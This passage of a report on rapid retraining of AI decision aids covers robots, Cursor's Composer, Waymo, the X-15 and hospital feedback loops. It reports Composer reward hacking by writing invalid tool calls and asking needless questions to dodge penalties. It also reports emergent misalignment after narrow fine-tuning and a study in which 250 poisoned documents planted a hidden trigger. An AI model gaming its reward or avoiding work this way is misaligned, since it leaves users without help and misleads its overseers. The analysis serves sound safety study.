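Overrides are similar to DAgger's labels because they come from situations that the system reached. But dispatchers override only when they notice a problem, while DAgger's expert labels every situation and is assumed to be always right. A service would come closer to DAgger if it also reviewed a sample of the recommendations that dispatchers accepted.

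### Robots that learn in an hour or two

A learner that copies corrections is also unlikely to do better than the person who gives them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses human corrections differently. It trains robot arms by reinforcement learning while a person stands by to take over.

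The operator first records about 1,200 examples of the task finished and unfinished, which takes around five minutes. The program uses these to train a classifier to recognise success from camera images. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that, the robot makes its own attempts and receives a reward only when the classifier detects success. If the robot gets stuck, the operator briefly steers it with a 3D mouse.

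The program stores the demonstrations in one collection, the robot's experience in another, and the takeovers in both. Every training batch draws half its examples from each collection, so the human examples keep their influence even when the robot's own attempts far outnumber them. The program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and shifts the robot towards actions with higher estimates, so it does not have to imitate the human examples.

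For comparison, the team trained other robots with HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person takes over when things go badly and the program copies the corrections. It used the same number of attempts and aimed for a similar number of takeovers. These are some of the results, each from 100 trials:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
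| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across all tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded every time, while the imitation methods succeeded 49.7 percent of the time. The corrections made a large difference on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48 percent of trials and never assembled the dashboard. It learned to flip an object in a pan without corrections.

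These results are strong evidence that a robot can stop making an error within hours. There is also some evidence that it can avoid similar errors, because the trained robots coped when researchers moved the motherboard or forced a gripper open, although the team reports those tests only as demonstrations. Training could hardly have made other skills worse, since each robot learned only one narrow task. The training times also measure how long a robot takes to learn a task, not how long it takes to repair a system already in service.

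Other laboratories have since found HIL-SERL less than perfect. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested it on five tasks of their own. It succeeded in 81 percent of attempts on average and 60 percent on the hardest task. They then added a model that detects when the robot has stopped making progress and steers it back without human help. Success rose to 88 percent, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 percent. The reduction in human effort is more convincing than the gain in success, which is only seven percentage points and could be due to chance.

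*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a much wider gap between its method, PACT, and HIL-SERL. On the hardest assembly task, HIL-SERL reached 10 percent success after 140 minutes, while PACT reached 62.5 percent after 122. PACT also cut average training time from 80.7 to 63 minutes.

Two other methods mainly save time or labour. *Res-HIL* (2026) reached high success rates sooner than HIL-SERL and with less human help, though both ended at a similar level on the harder version of its task. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced human interventions with automatic ones, and its robot reached 100 percent success at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

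Human help can make a half-trained system look better than it is, so *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if no one helped. A dispatch service needs a similar rule. If it judges a new version by how fast ambulances arrive, a dispatcher who quietly corrects every bad route will make the version look repaired.

*GAINS* (2026) points out that human interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy, although earlier methods of learning from takeovers assumed reliable feedback. HIL-SERL partly avoids this problem because its reward comes from the finished task. For example, a robot's camera can show within seconds whether a memory card is in its slot. Few decision aids get feedback this quick and clear.

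### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions, can release a new version as often as every five hours. In March 2026 the company published results from an A/B test, in which some users get the old version and others the new one:

- The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.
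- Waiting time fell by 10.3 percent.

Comparing users at the same time gives better evidence than comparing this week with last week, but the company doesn't report the number of users, the margin of error or the starting levels. The first two outcome measures are also probably close to the reactions that the training rewards. The results indicate a modest average improvement, but they don't show whether any particular error stopped or whether some kinds of work became worse.

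Rapid retraining also produced new faults, because the model learned ways to score well without completing the task. Composer uses tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command, by writing requests in a fixed format. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid request, so those examples could not bring a penalty. Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

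The other exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not be penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often right when an instruction is unclear, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop, and its rate of editing would have kept falling. The engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

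Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will object, which turns each exploit into a bug report. This is a fair point where users can see that they didn't get what they asked for. But monitoring revealed the needless questions, not complaints, and the company does not report whether either exploit came back in another form.

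The equivalent in an ambulance service would be an aid that returns "no recommendation" on difficult calls because dispatchers can override it only when it makes a recommendation. Its override rate would fall, but dispatchers would lose its help on the calls where they needed it most. Developers could detect this by tracking how often the aid makes a recommendation, separately for easy and difficult calls.

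### The Air Force sprints

The US Air Force has come closest to trying fast correction of decision aids used in dangerous work, though only in simulations. Its two-week DASH experiments bring software companies and military crews together to build planning tools.

In the summer of 2025, the tools in DASH 2 matched weapons and aircraft to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force as saying that software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while a crew took 16 minutes to produce three. He also said that not all of the software's options were viable, giving the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather.

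This error is similar to the one with the closed bridge. A rule about infrared sensors and cloud would prevent it, but would not cover laser-guided weapons, which also have trouble with cloud. To prevent similar errors, developers would need to give the software the limits of every sensor along with the weather. Claude said that two weeks was not enough time to build in checks.

According to the U.S. Air Force, one adjustment to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. This is a projection, and the Air Force doesn't describe any run of the adjusted algorithm. If developers calculated the figure from the same problems that exposed the fault, the gain on new problems could be smaller. The adjustment could also cause new errors that the net figure doesn't show. A rise from 70 to 90 valid recommendations out of 100 could mean that it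 corrected 20 and made none invalid, or that it corrected 28 and made eight invalid.

In DASH 3, the autumn trial, the best tool scored 97 percent and the human crews 48 percent. The tools had a different job this time, drawing up whole courses of action, so the rise from 70 to 97 percent does not show how well earlier errors were fixed. Only one of the six tools scored 97 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, told Breaking Defense that that tool's makers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written briefing into a form the software could use. The crews had about 20 pages to read and worked under deliberate time pressure.

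The MASH experiment of May 2026 came closer to testing correction itself. Six companies and a military team built tools for three linked planning tasks, and airmen and members of the Space Force looked for faults in the tools. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the developers sat directly behind the operators, heard their complaints immediately and made changes rapidly. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, saw "a remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of the plans in the second week.

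The corrections may well have helped, but the crews also had a week to practise with the tools and learn the scenario. The Air Force reports no control group. One captain said that his team had needed up to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, but that gain combines the effects of having the tool, improving it and practising with it. If some crews had kept the first week's software through the second week, comparing them with the other crews would have shown how much the changes helped.

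Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis was still under way and described only initial trends, chiefly faster decisions. Another DASH sprint did include a baseline. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes runs with and without the companies' software, measured in real time, but gives no figures. Such a comparison can show whether a tool helps, but to learn whether a correction helped, the Air Force would have to run the old and new versions of the same tool on the same problems.

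### Waymo and the school buses

Laboratory trials end too soon to show whether a repair lasts. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is a case with more than a year of history and a fix that regulators have followed unusually closely. However, its software is a driving system rather than a decision aid, so no operator approves each action. Public documents also do not establish whether the company retrained a model or changed the software in some other way.

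American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus but drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the error to a software release in August. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, and a car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

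This was a regression, produced by an old feature and a new prediction method in combination.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty release, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix ahead of schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
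| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo finished updating its cars 56 days after the first known case. It decided to release a fix after 38 days, then spent six days preparing the release and 12 rolling it out. Faster retraining would have shortened only part of this. Noticing the pattern sooner might have saved more time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports, not the company's monitoring, prompted the regulator's investigation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

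A release had introduced the fault, so rolling it back might have removed the fault, but would also have undone whatever else the release had improved. The recall report mentions no rollback. The Austin school district in Texas had also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the busiest times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked about both that request and a software fix (Topka, 2025). Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

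In 2026 Waymo did limit its cars' operation in response to other faults. After trouble at construction zones, it restricted motorway driving until it had found the causes, according to a recall report filed with NHTSA (2026). Another notice from NHTSA (2026) says that after some cars drove into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a repair.

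The school-bus incidents continued after the fix. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had counted 19 by late November, including five after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, but that cannot explain the incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

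NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, states that five other vehicles passed the same bus and nobody crashed. The immediate cause seems to have been a person's wrong answer, which Waymo's November fix was not designed to prevent. A repair can completely remove one cause of an error but leave others that put children at the bus stop in the same danger. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that investigators took up a further case from 25 March.

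On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and notes that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

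The regulator's statement could be true even if the fix greatly reduced incidents. Most of the cars had the faulty release for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. Suppose there were 12 incidents in those two months and 18 in the ten months of school that followed. Then 60 percent of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70 percent. Without the real counts and the distance the cars drove near school buses in each period, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the incident rate fell in this way.

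Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but only weak evidence that the errors have stopped, because the period includes the school holidays and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case. In its query, NHTSA will examine the causes of the later incidents as well as the fix.

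## How fast updating can cause new failures

A Waymo software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements caused a fault in how they handled school buses. Any update can have such side effects, and rapid updating gives developers less time to look for them. Rapid updating also causes problems when corrections arrive late, when the aid's advice has altered the data used to retrain it, or when someone supplies false feedback.

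### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when new training severely damages a model's earlier abilities. It happens because the model uses the same parameters for many tasks. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* explains that training adjusts these parameters for the current task and can overwrite what earlier tasks needed, especially in small models or where tasks overlap. The same thing happened on a small scale with the travel-time formula, when correcting it for one delayed trip made its estimate for another less accurate.

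How much a language model forgets during retraining seems to depend on whose answers it trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on correct answers, usually written by someone other than the model. In reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses, the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared the two methods on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. The team traced the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers, not to other features of the algorithm.

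A likely reason is that a model needs only a small change to favour something it already tends to produce. In *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers trained dozens of models with each method under different settings. The further a new model's probabilities had moved from the old model's, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot.

Suppose a dispatch aid is equally likely to propose the bridge and the tunnel for a midnight call, and developers want the tunnel. Retraining could raise the tunnel's probability to 60 percent or to 99 percent. Either change fixes the error if the aid always proposes the more likely route. One common form of the divergence between the old and new probabilities is 0.02 for the smaller change and 1.6 for the larger, about 80 times as much. On this evidence, the larger change is more likely to damage something else the aid does, even though it looks more decisive.

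The usual protection against forgetting is to replay old examples alongside new ones, and this also works better with the model's own answers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests on three language models that learned several tasks in sequence. In the worst case, fine-tuning without replay lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. Replaying the model's own answers cut the loss to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10 percent. With a budget of 1 percent, the loss was 2.29 points, 46 percent less than with ordinary replay. Replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, so the answers apparently also have to be good.

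All these results are averages over standard test questions, and an average can hide the loss of a rare skill. If four of a dispatch service's 2,000 stored cases involve the ferry, a random 1 percent sample has a 96 percent chance of missing all four. Even a 10 percent sample misses all four about two times in three. Developers therefore have to deliberately include rare and dangerous cases in replay. Goodman and colleagues' Navy prototype also has a monitor that stores a set of test cases and checks for forgetting while the system is in use.

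### Emergent misalignment

Forgetting makes a model less capable. Narrow training can also change how a language model tends to behave in areas unrelated to that training.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. When they then asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people's interests. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

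In the experiment's comparison groups, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. The faulty code therefore cannot be the whole cause. The apparent deception of the user also seems to matter.

Other kinds of bad example have a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered the score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then tried to repair the model with steering, which pushes its internal activity in a chosen direction as it answers, in this case towards honesty. With one variant of steering, honesty rose to 79.4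 percent, but 24.2 percent of answers were still misaligned. With the other, the figures were 74.6 and 20.8 percent. Both honesty scores were well above the original model's, so a test of honesty alone would have missed the remaining misalignment.

The damage from narrow training is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate changed during training, to see if they could teach a model one narrow lesson with less harm to its other behaviour. They found no strong case in which the model learned the lesson as well and behaved better elsewhere. This is discouraging for developers who hope to solve the problem by adjusting training settings, although the result concerns a single training task. The model's internal activity before the narrow training also helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly.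 Developers might eventually use such predictions to decide what to test first.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a decision aid. The risk concerns aids built on language models, since a small travel-time formula has no general character to corrupt. The experiments also used only bad examples, whereas mistaken overrides are mostly honest errors mixed with good corrections. Still, more than half of the invented dispatch aid's 175 overrides were wrong, so a large share of the examples could be bad if an aid trains on unreviewed overrides. A sensible precaution is to test a retrained language model on subjects far from the fault that prompted the retraining.

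### Correcting the same error twice

An update can overshoot even when the feedback is accurate. Suppose roadworks begin on the bridge and the aid's estimates for bridge trips become ten minutes too low. Each night the developers raise the estimates by 80 percent of the latest error they know about. If they have that day's results, the error falls to 2 minutes, then 0.4, and continues to shrink.

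If the results arrive one update late, then on the second night the developers still see the old error of 10 minutes, although the actual error is now only 2 minutes. They add another 8 minutes, and the estimates become 6 minutes too high.

The general rule is:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t−d)

Here e(t) is the error after t updates, k is the fraction that each update corrects, and d is the age of the feedback, counted in updates. The table shows e(t) when k is 0.8 and the error was 10 minutes before the corrections began. A negative number means the estimate is too high.

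| Updates made | No delay (d = 0) | One update late (d = 1) | Two updates late (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |

With a delay of one update, the error swings back and forth but gradually dies away, while with a delay of two, the swings grow without limit. After the sixth update the error is only 0.4 minutes, and a developer who checked then would probably declare the problem solved.

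The error settles only if k is above zero and below 2 sin(π/(4d+2)). That upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one update and 0.62 with a delay of two, so with k at 0.8 the error settles in the first two columns but not in the third. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, gives the same condition in terms of a cosine and credits it to Levin and May (1976) and to Kuruklis.

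The limit matters for rapid retraining because d is measured in updates, not days. Feedback that takes two days to arrive is two updates old if the developers update daily. If they update every five hours, as Cursor can, it is about ten updates old, and the limit on k falls to 0.15. Developers who update more often therefore have to make smaller updates, unless they also get feedback faster.

The same arithmetic applies to large training runs in which many computers train one network in parallel, because some finish their calculations after the parameters have changed. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the limit above for such training, where k is the step size times the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it curves). They then took a trained image-recognition network, introduced delays and continued training with various step sizes. The largest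 step that did not drive the network away from its solution shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. At a delay of 32 updates, the formula's limit is about one forty-first of the original step. The usual form of momentum, a common technique that carries part of each change into the next, reduced the safe step further.

Developers can reduce the overshoot by making a smaller correction in each update. With k at 0.3 and a delay of two updates, the dispatch aid overshoots by at most 2.6 minutes and then settles. Developers can also wait for the results of one update before making the next. Or they can run the old trips through the current version and correct only the error that remains, which avoids counting the same error twice. Replaying old trips works for travel times but less well for overrides and ratings, because nobody has overridden or rated the new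 version's answers.

Slow correction also has drawbacks. In tests by Goodman and colleagues, retraining kept the system useful well beyond its original training data when the images changed more slowly, but made no significant difference to accuracy when they changed quickly. A service that adjusts to the roadworks too cautiously may still be correcting for them after they have ended.

The formula assumes one error and a fixed target, while a real update changes many estimates in a city that is itself changing. It leaves out random variation, which an aid that makes large corrections will also respond to. It also leaves out dispatchers, who may learn to add ten minutes in their heads and keep doing so after the developers have added the same ten minutes to the aid. And it assumes that the updates continue, though in practice someone would notice a 20-minute error and stop them. The formula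 is useful as a warning about the direction of the effect, but not for choosing k for an ambulance service.

### The loss of the X-15

The X-15, an American rocket-powered research plane, had a flight control system that adjusted the strength of its own corrections. On 15 November 1967 one of these planes broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

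The controller compared the plane's rotation with the rotation the pilot had asked for and moved the control surfaces to close the gap. Its gain, rather like k in the formula, set how far the surfaces moved for a given gap. The right gain changes during a flight because a tail surface has a strong effect in dense air but almost none at the edge of space. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system found a suitable gain without measuring the air, by raising the gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability and then holding the oscillation below a preset level.

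The adaptive system worked well for most of its 65 flights. Pilots preferred the adaptive X-15 to the two with fixed gains in the thin air at the top of a flight and on the way back down. The adaptive system steadied the plane earlier, and one pilot mentioned having time for "sightseeing".

However, the gain was often wrong. It climbed to its maximum in thin air and should have dropped as the plane descended, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the drop. Sharp stick movements and electrical noise could lower the gain just when the pilot needed it. The control surfaces also could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, so they carried out large commands late. A high gain combined with a delay makes corrections overshoot. On two flights, pitch control used all of the tail's available movement, and the pilot briefly could not control the plane's roll.

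*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs Adams's last flight. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to spark and disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights. Ground controllers had signs of trouble in their own data but kept telling him that he was on course and looking good. The plane drifted sideways, and just under four minutes after launch Adams reported that he was in a spin.

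The pilot came out of the spin half a minute later, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller went into a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at full speed. The plane began to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the plane. They think it would probably not have happened if Adams had switched off the adaptive system when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. But they give more weight to other failures. Managers had not required tests of the experimental equipment, and neither the plane's design nor the ground controllers alerted Adams to the danger. They believe he could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission in time. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes a combination of electrical,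 control and instrument failures.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, place more of the blame on the controller. They simulated the flight, assuming that the disturbance had made one control surface 80 percent less effective, and found that the adaptive gains could not compensate. A modern design with a mathematical guarantee of stability recovered from the same failure. They overstate this result when they say that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers, because the 80 percent was an assumption and the simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. No control system would have repaired the electrical fault or passed the ground controllers' evidence to Adams.

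### Adaptation within limits

NASA still uses adaptive control in the Space Launch System (SLS), its rocket for flights to the Moon. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the SLS controller borrows from the X-15. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) explain in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* how the controller's designers restricted it.

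A conventional controller, with settings that engineers worked out before the flight, does the main job. The adaptive part only multiplies that controller's commands by a gain, which can never go below 0.5 or above 2. Within those limits, the gain changes roughly like this:

rate of change of gain = c × (A × tracking error − B × oscillation − (gain − 1))

The positive constants A, B and c set how strongly the gain responds. If the rocket reacts too sluggishly, the tracking error raises the gain. If the controls start to oscillate rapidly, the second term lowers it. The last term brings the gain back to 1, where the adaptive part has no effect. The X-15's controller pushed toward the edge of instability on every flight, whereas this one stays close to a known design unless something goes wrong, and engineers can switch it off.

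The team tested the controller on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion through 95 simulated ascents, then spent two years analyzing the controller's stability in detail. In simulations, the adaptive part nearly doubled the safety margin. On the rocket's first flight, which carried no crew, in November 2022, the gain generally stayed within 10 percent of 1. It moved further in one axis while the boosters were burning out, but stayed within the range the engineers had predicted. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm in normal conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether the controller could save a rocket in trouble, because the adaptive part hardly had to act.

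Developers could similarly cap how far one update may move any of a decision aid's estimates, pull its parameters back towards the last fully checked version, and keep a rollback ready. Caps suit travel times and doses better than choices between routes. For example, an aid that has shifted halfway from favouring the bridge to favouring the tunnel may still send the ambulance to a closed barrier at midnight.

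### Warnings that make themselves look false

A decision aid also changes the data its next version learns from. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. An aid flags 150, including 80 of those 100. Before doctors start acting on the warnings, 53 percent of flagged patients deteriorate.

Then the doctors treat everyone the aid flags, and the treatment prevents 95 percent of the deteriorations. The records now show this:

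| Patients | Number | Deteriorated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and treated | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| Not flagged | 850 | 20 | 2.4% |

The aid has prevented 76 deteriorations, yet these figures make its warnings look almost worthless. A model retrained on this data would learn that the warning signs are harmless and stop flagging patients who have them. Those patients would then go untreated and deteriorate, and the next retraining would bring the warnings back. This is another case of overcorrection, and each cycle would harm patients.

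*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) tested the problem in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulation varied how often doctors followed a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. With a death-prediction model set to catch 90 percent of deaths, a single round of retraining reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by 9 to 39 percent. Specificity also fell by 8 to 15 percent when a death-prediction model was built after doctors had begun using a kidney-injury model, so hospitals cannot avoid the problem by retraining only one model at a time. No single way of updating worked in every case. The ranges are wide because the results depend on how often doctors follow predictions and how well treatments work,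 which hospitals rarely know in advance.

Updating can also reinforce a model's mistakes if people record its predictions as facts. Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated clinicians who trusted a model enough to enter its mistakes in the records, and the model got worse as developers updated it on those records. For example, if clinicians record 100 real cases and accept 30 false alarms, the next version trains on 130 "cases", nearly a quarter of them false. Goodman and colleagues' prototype could have a similar problem, because it adds images to its own training data when it has labelled them with high confidence.

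Newer work suggests that ordinary accuracy checks can miss this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that a model can harm patients and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after doctors start using it. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do badly, and the forecast looks right.

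The easiest remedy is to record whether the operator saw the warning and what they did next, so that developers can avoid mistaking a prevented emergency for a false alarm. Developers still have to estimate what would have happened without treatment, which is hard because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. Data from before the aid was introduced can help until patients or treatments change.

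Withholding some warnings at random would give a much clearer answer, but in this example it would harm patients. If the hospital withheld 15 of the 150 warnings, about eight of those patients would deteriorate, and treatment would have saved nearly all of them. An ambulance service might reasonably run such a test on a warning about a five-minute delay. For deadly conditions, it is better to use comparisons that are available anyway, such as with hospitals that have not yet installed the aid.

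### False and hostile feedback

Some feedback is false. A dispatcher may reject long trips near the end of a shift and blame the route. A crew may misreport problems with a hospital it dislikes, and someone with access to the system may enter false reports to damage it.

A few people can have a large effect if the training program counts every correction equally. Suppose 18 dispatchers each submit five honest corrections about a route, and two others each submit 60 false ones. Those two are 10 percent of the dispatchers but supply 120 of the 210 corrections, or 57 percent. If the program accepts at most five corrections per person on each subject, their share falls to 10 percent.

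Limiting the influence of each contribution helps with numerical feedback. If five crews report trips of 14, 14, 15, 15 and 16 minutes and a sixth falsely reports 60, the average is 22.3 minutes, but the median, the middle value, is still 15. Developers who retrain a large model can similarly calculate how much each contributor's examples would change its parameters, and scale down any change above a set limit before combining the changes.

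A small amount of false data can corrupt a model even when it is mixed with a large amount of accurate data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) inserted harmful documents into the training data of language models of several sizes. About 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in each model, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The fault appeared only when a particular phrase was present, so an average score would barely have reflected it. The documents were part of the models' original training data, not operators' feedback, but the result is a reason to limit the number of items from one source as well as their share of the total.

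Limits on individual influence fail if one person can open several accounts or if a group acts together. They offer little protection in rare kinds of cases that only two or three people handle. They can also suppress a correction from the only dispatcher who knows that a bridge is closed, so corrections about checkable facts should go to someone who can check them rather than to a vote.

Weighting operators by skill, as Singh and colleagues propose for clinicians, has the opposite effect. With the invented values used earlier, a correction from the most skilled doctor counts eleven times as much as one from the least skilled. This is useful while the skilled doctor is honest and careful, but someone who steals that doctor's account can do eleven times as much damage as someone who steals the least skilled doctor's.

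Rapid updating leaves less time to notice false corrections. If they arrive on Monday morning and the aid retrains every five hours, several versions may have learned from them by Tuesday. Going back one version would then not be enough. The developers would need to know who supplied each correction and which version first trained on it, return to the version before the false corrections were first used, and retrain without them.

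## Whether operators can still predict a system that keeps changing

An update can work as its developers intended and still make an aid harder to work with. After a year with the dispatch aid, an experienced dispatcher knows that its routes are reliable by day but doubtful once the bridge has closed. A new version may fix some of the errors she has learned to expect and introduce others she has never seen.

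### Three meanings of predictability

People who call a system predictable may mean any of three things:

- The same input always gives the same output.
- Engineers can state limits that the system's behaviour will stay within.
- Operators know when the system is likely to be wrong.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. The small travel-time formula gives the same answer every time, but a dispatcher who has never compared its estimates with real trips cannot tell where it fails. An aid that picks at random between two equally good hospitals can give different answers to identical calls, yet a dispatcher can know exactly when to trust it. NASA's SLS controller changes its gain during flight, but engineers know the gain will stay between 0.5 and 2.

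In a control room, the operators' own knowledge matters most, because a dispatcher may have only seconds to accept or reject a recommendation. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator's judgement of an aid's reliability as a key influence on how well the two work together, since people accept more advice from an aid they consider reliable. But a dispatcher who knows only that the aid is right 95 percent of the time has no reason to check one call rather than another. If she knows that most errors happen at night near the river, she can check those calls and accept the rest. Researchers call this knowledge a mental model of the aid.

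### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of how far an update disturbs what operators know:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the dispatch service runs both versions of its aid on 1,000 stored cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
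|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent, and the compatibility score is 920/950, or 96.8 percent. An accurate new version will almost always score highly. Even if its 40 errors were unrelated to the old version's, about 38 of them would fall on cases the old version got right, and the score would still be 96 percent. For an accurate aid, the number of correct answers that became errors, here 30, is more informative than the percentage.

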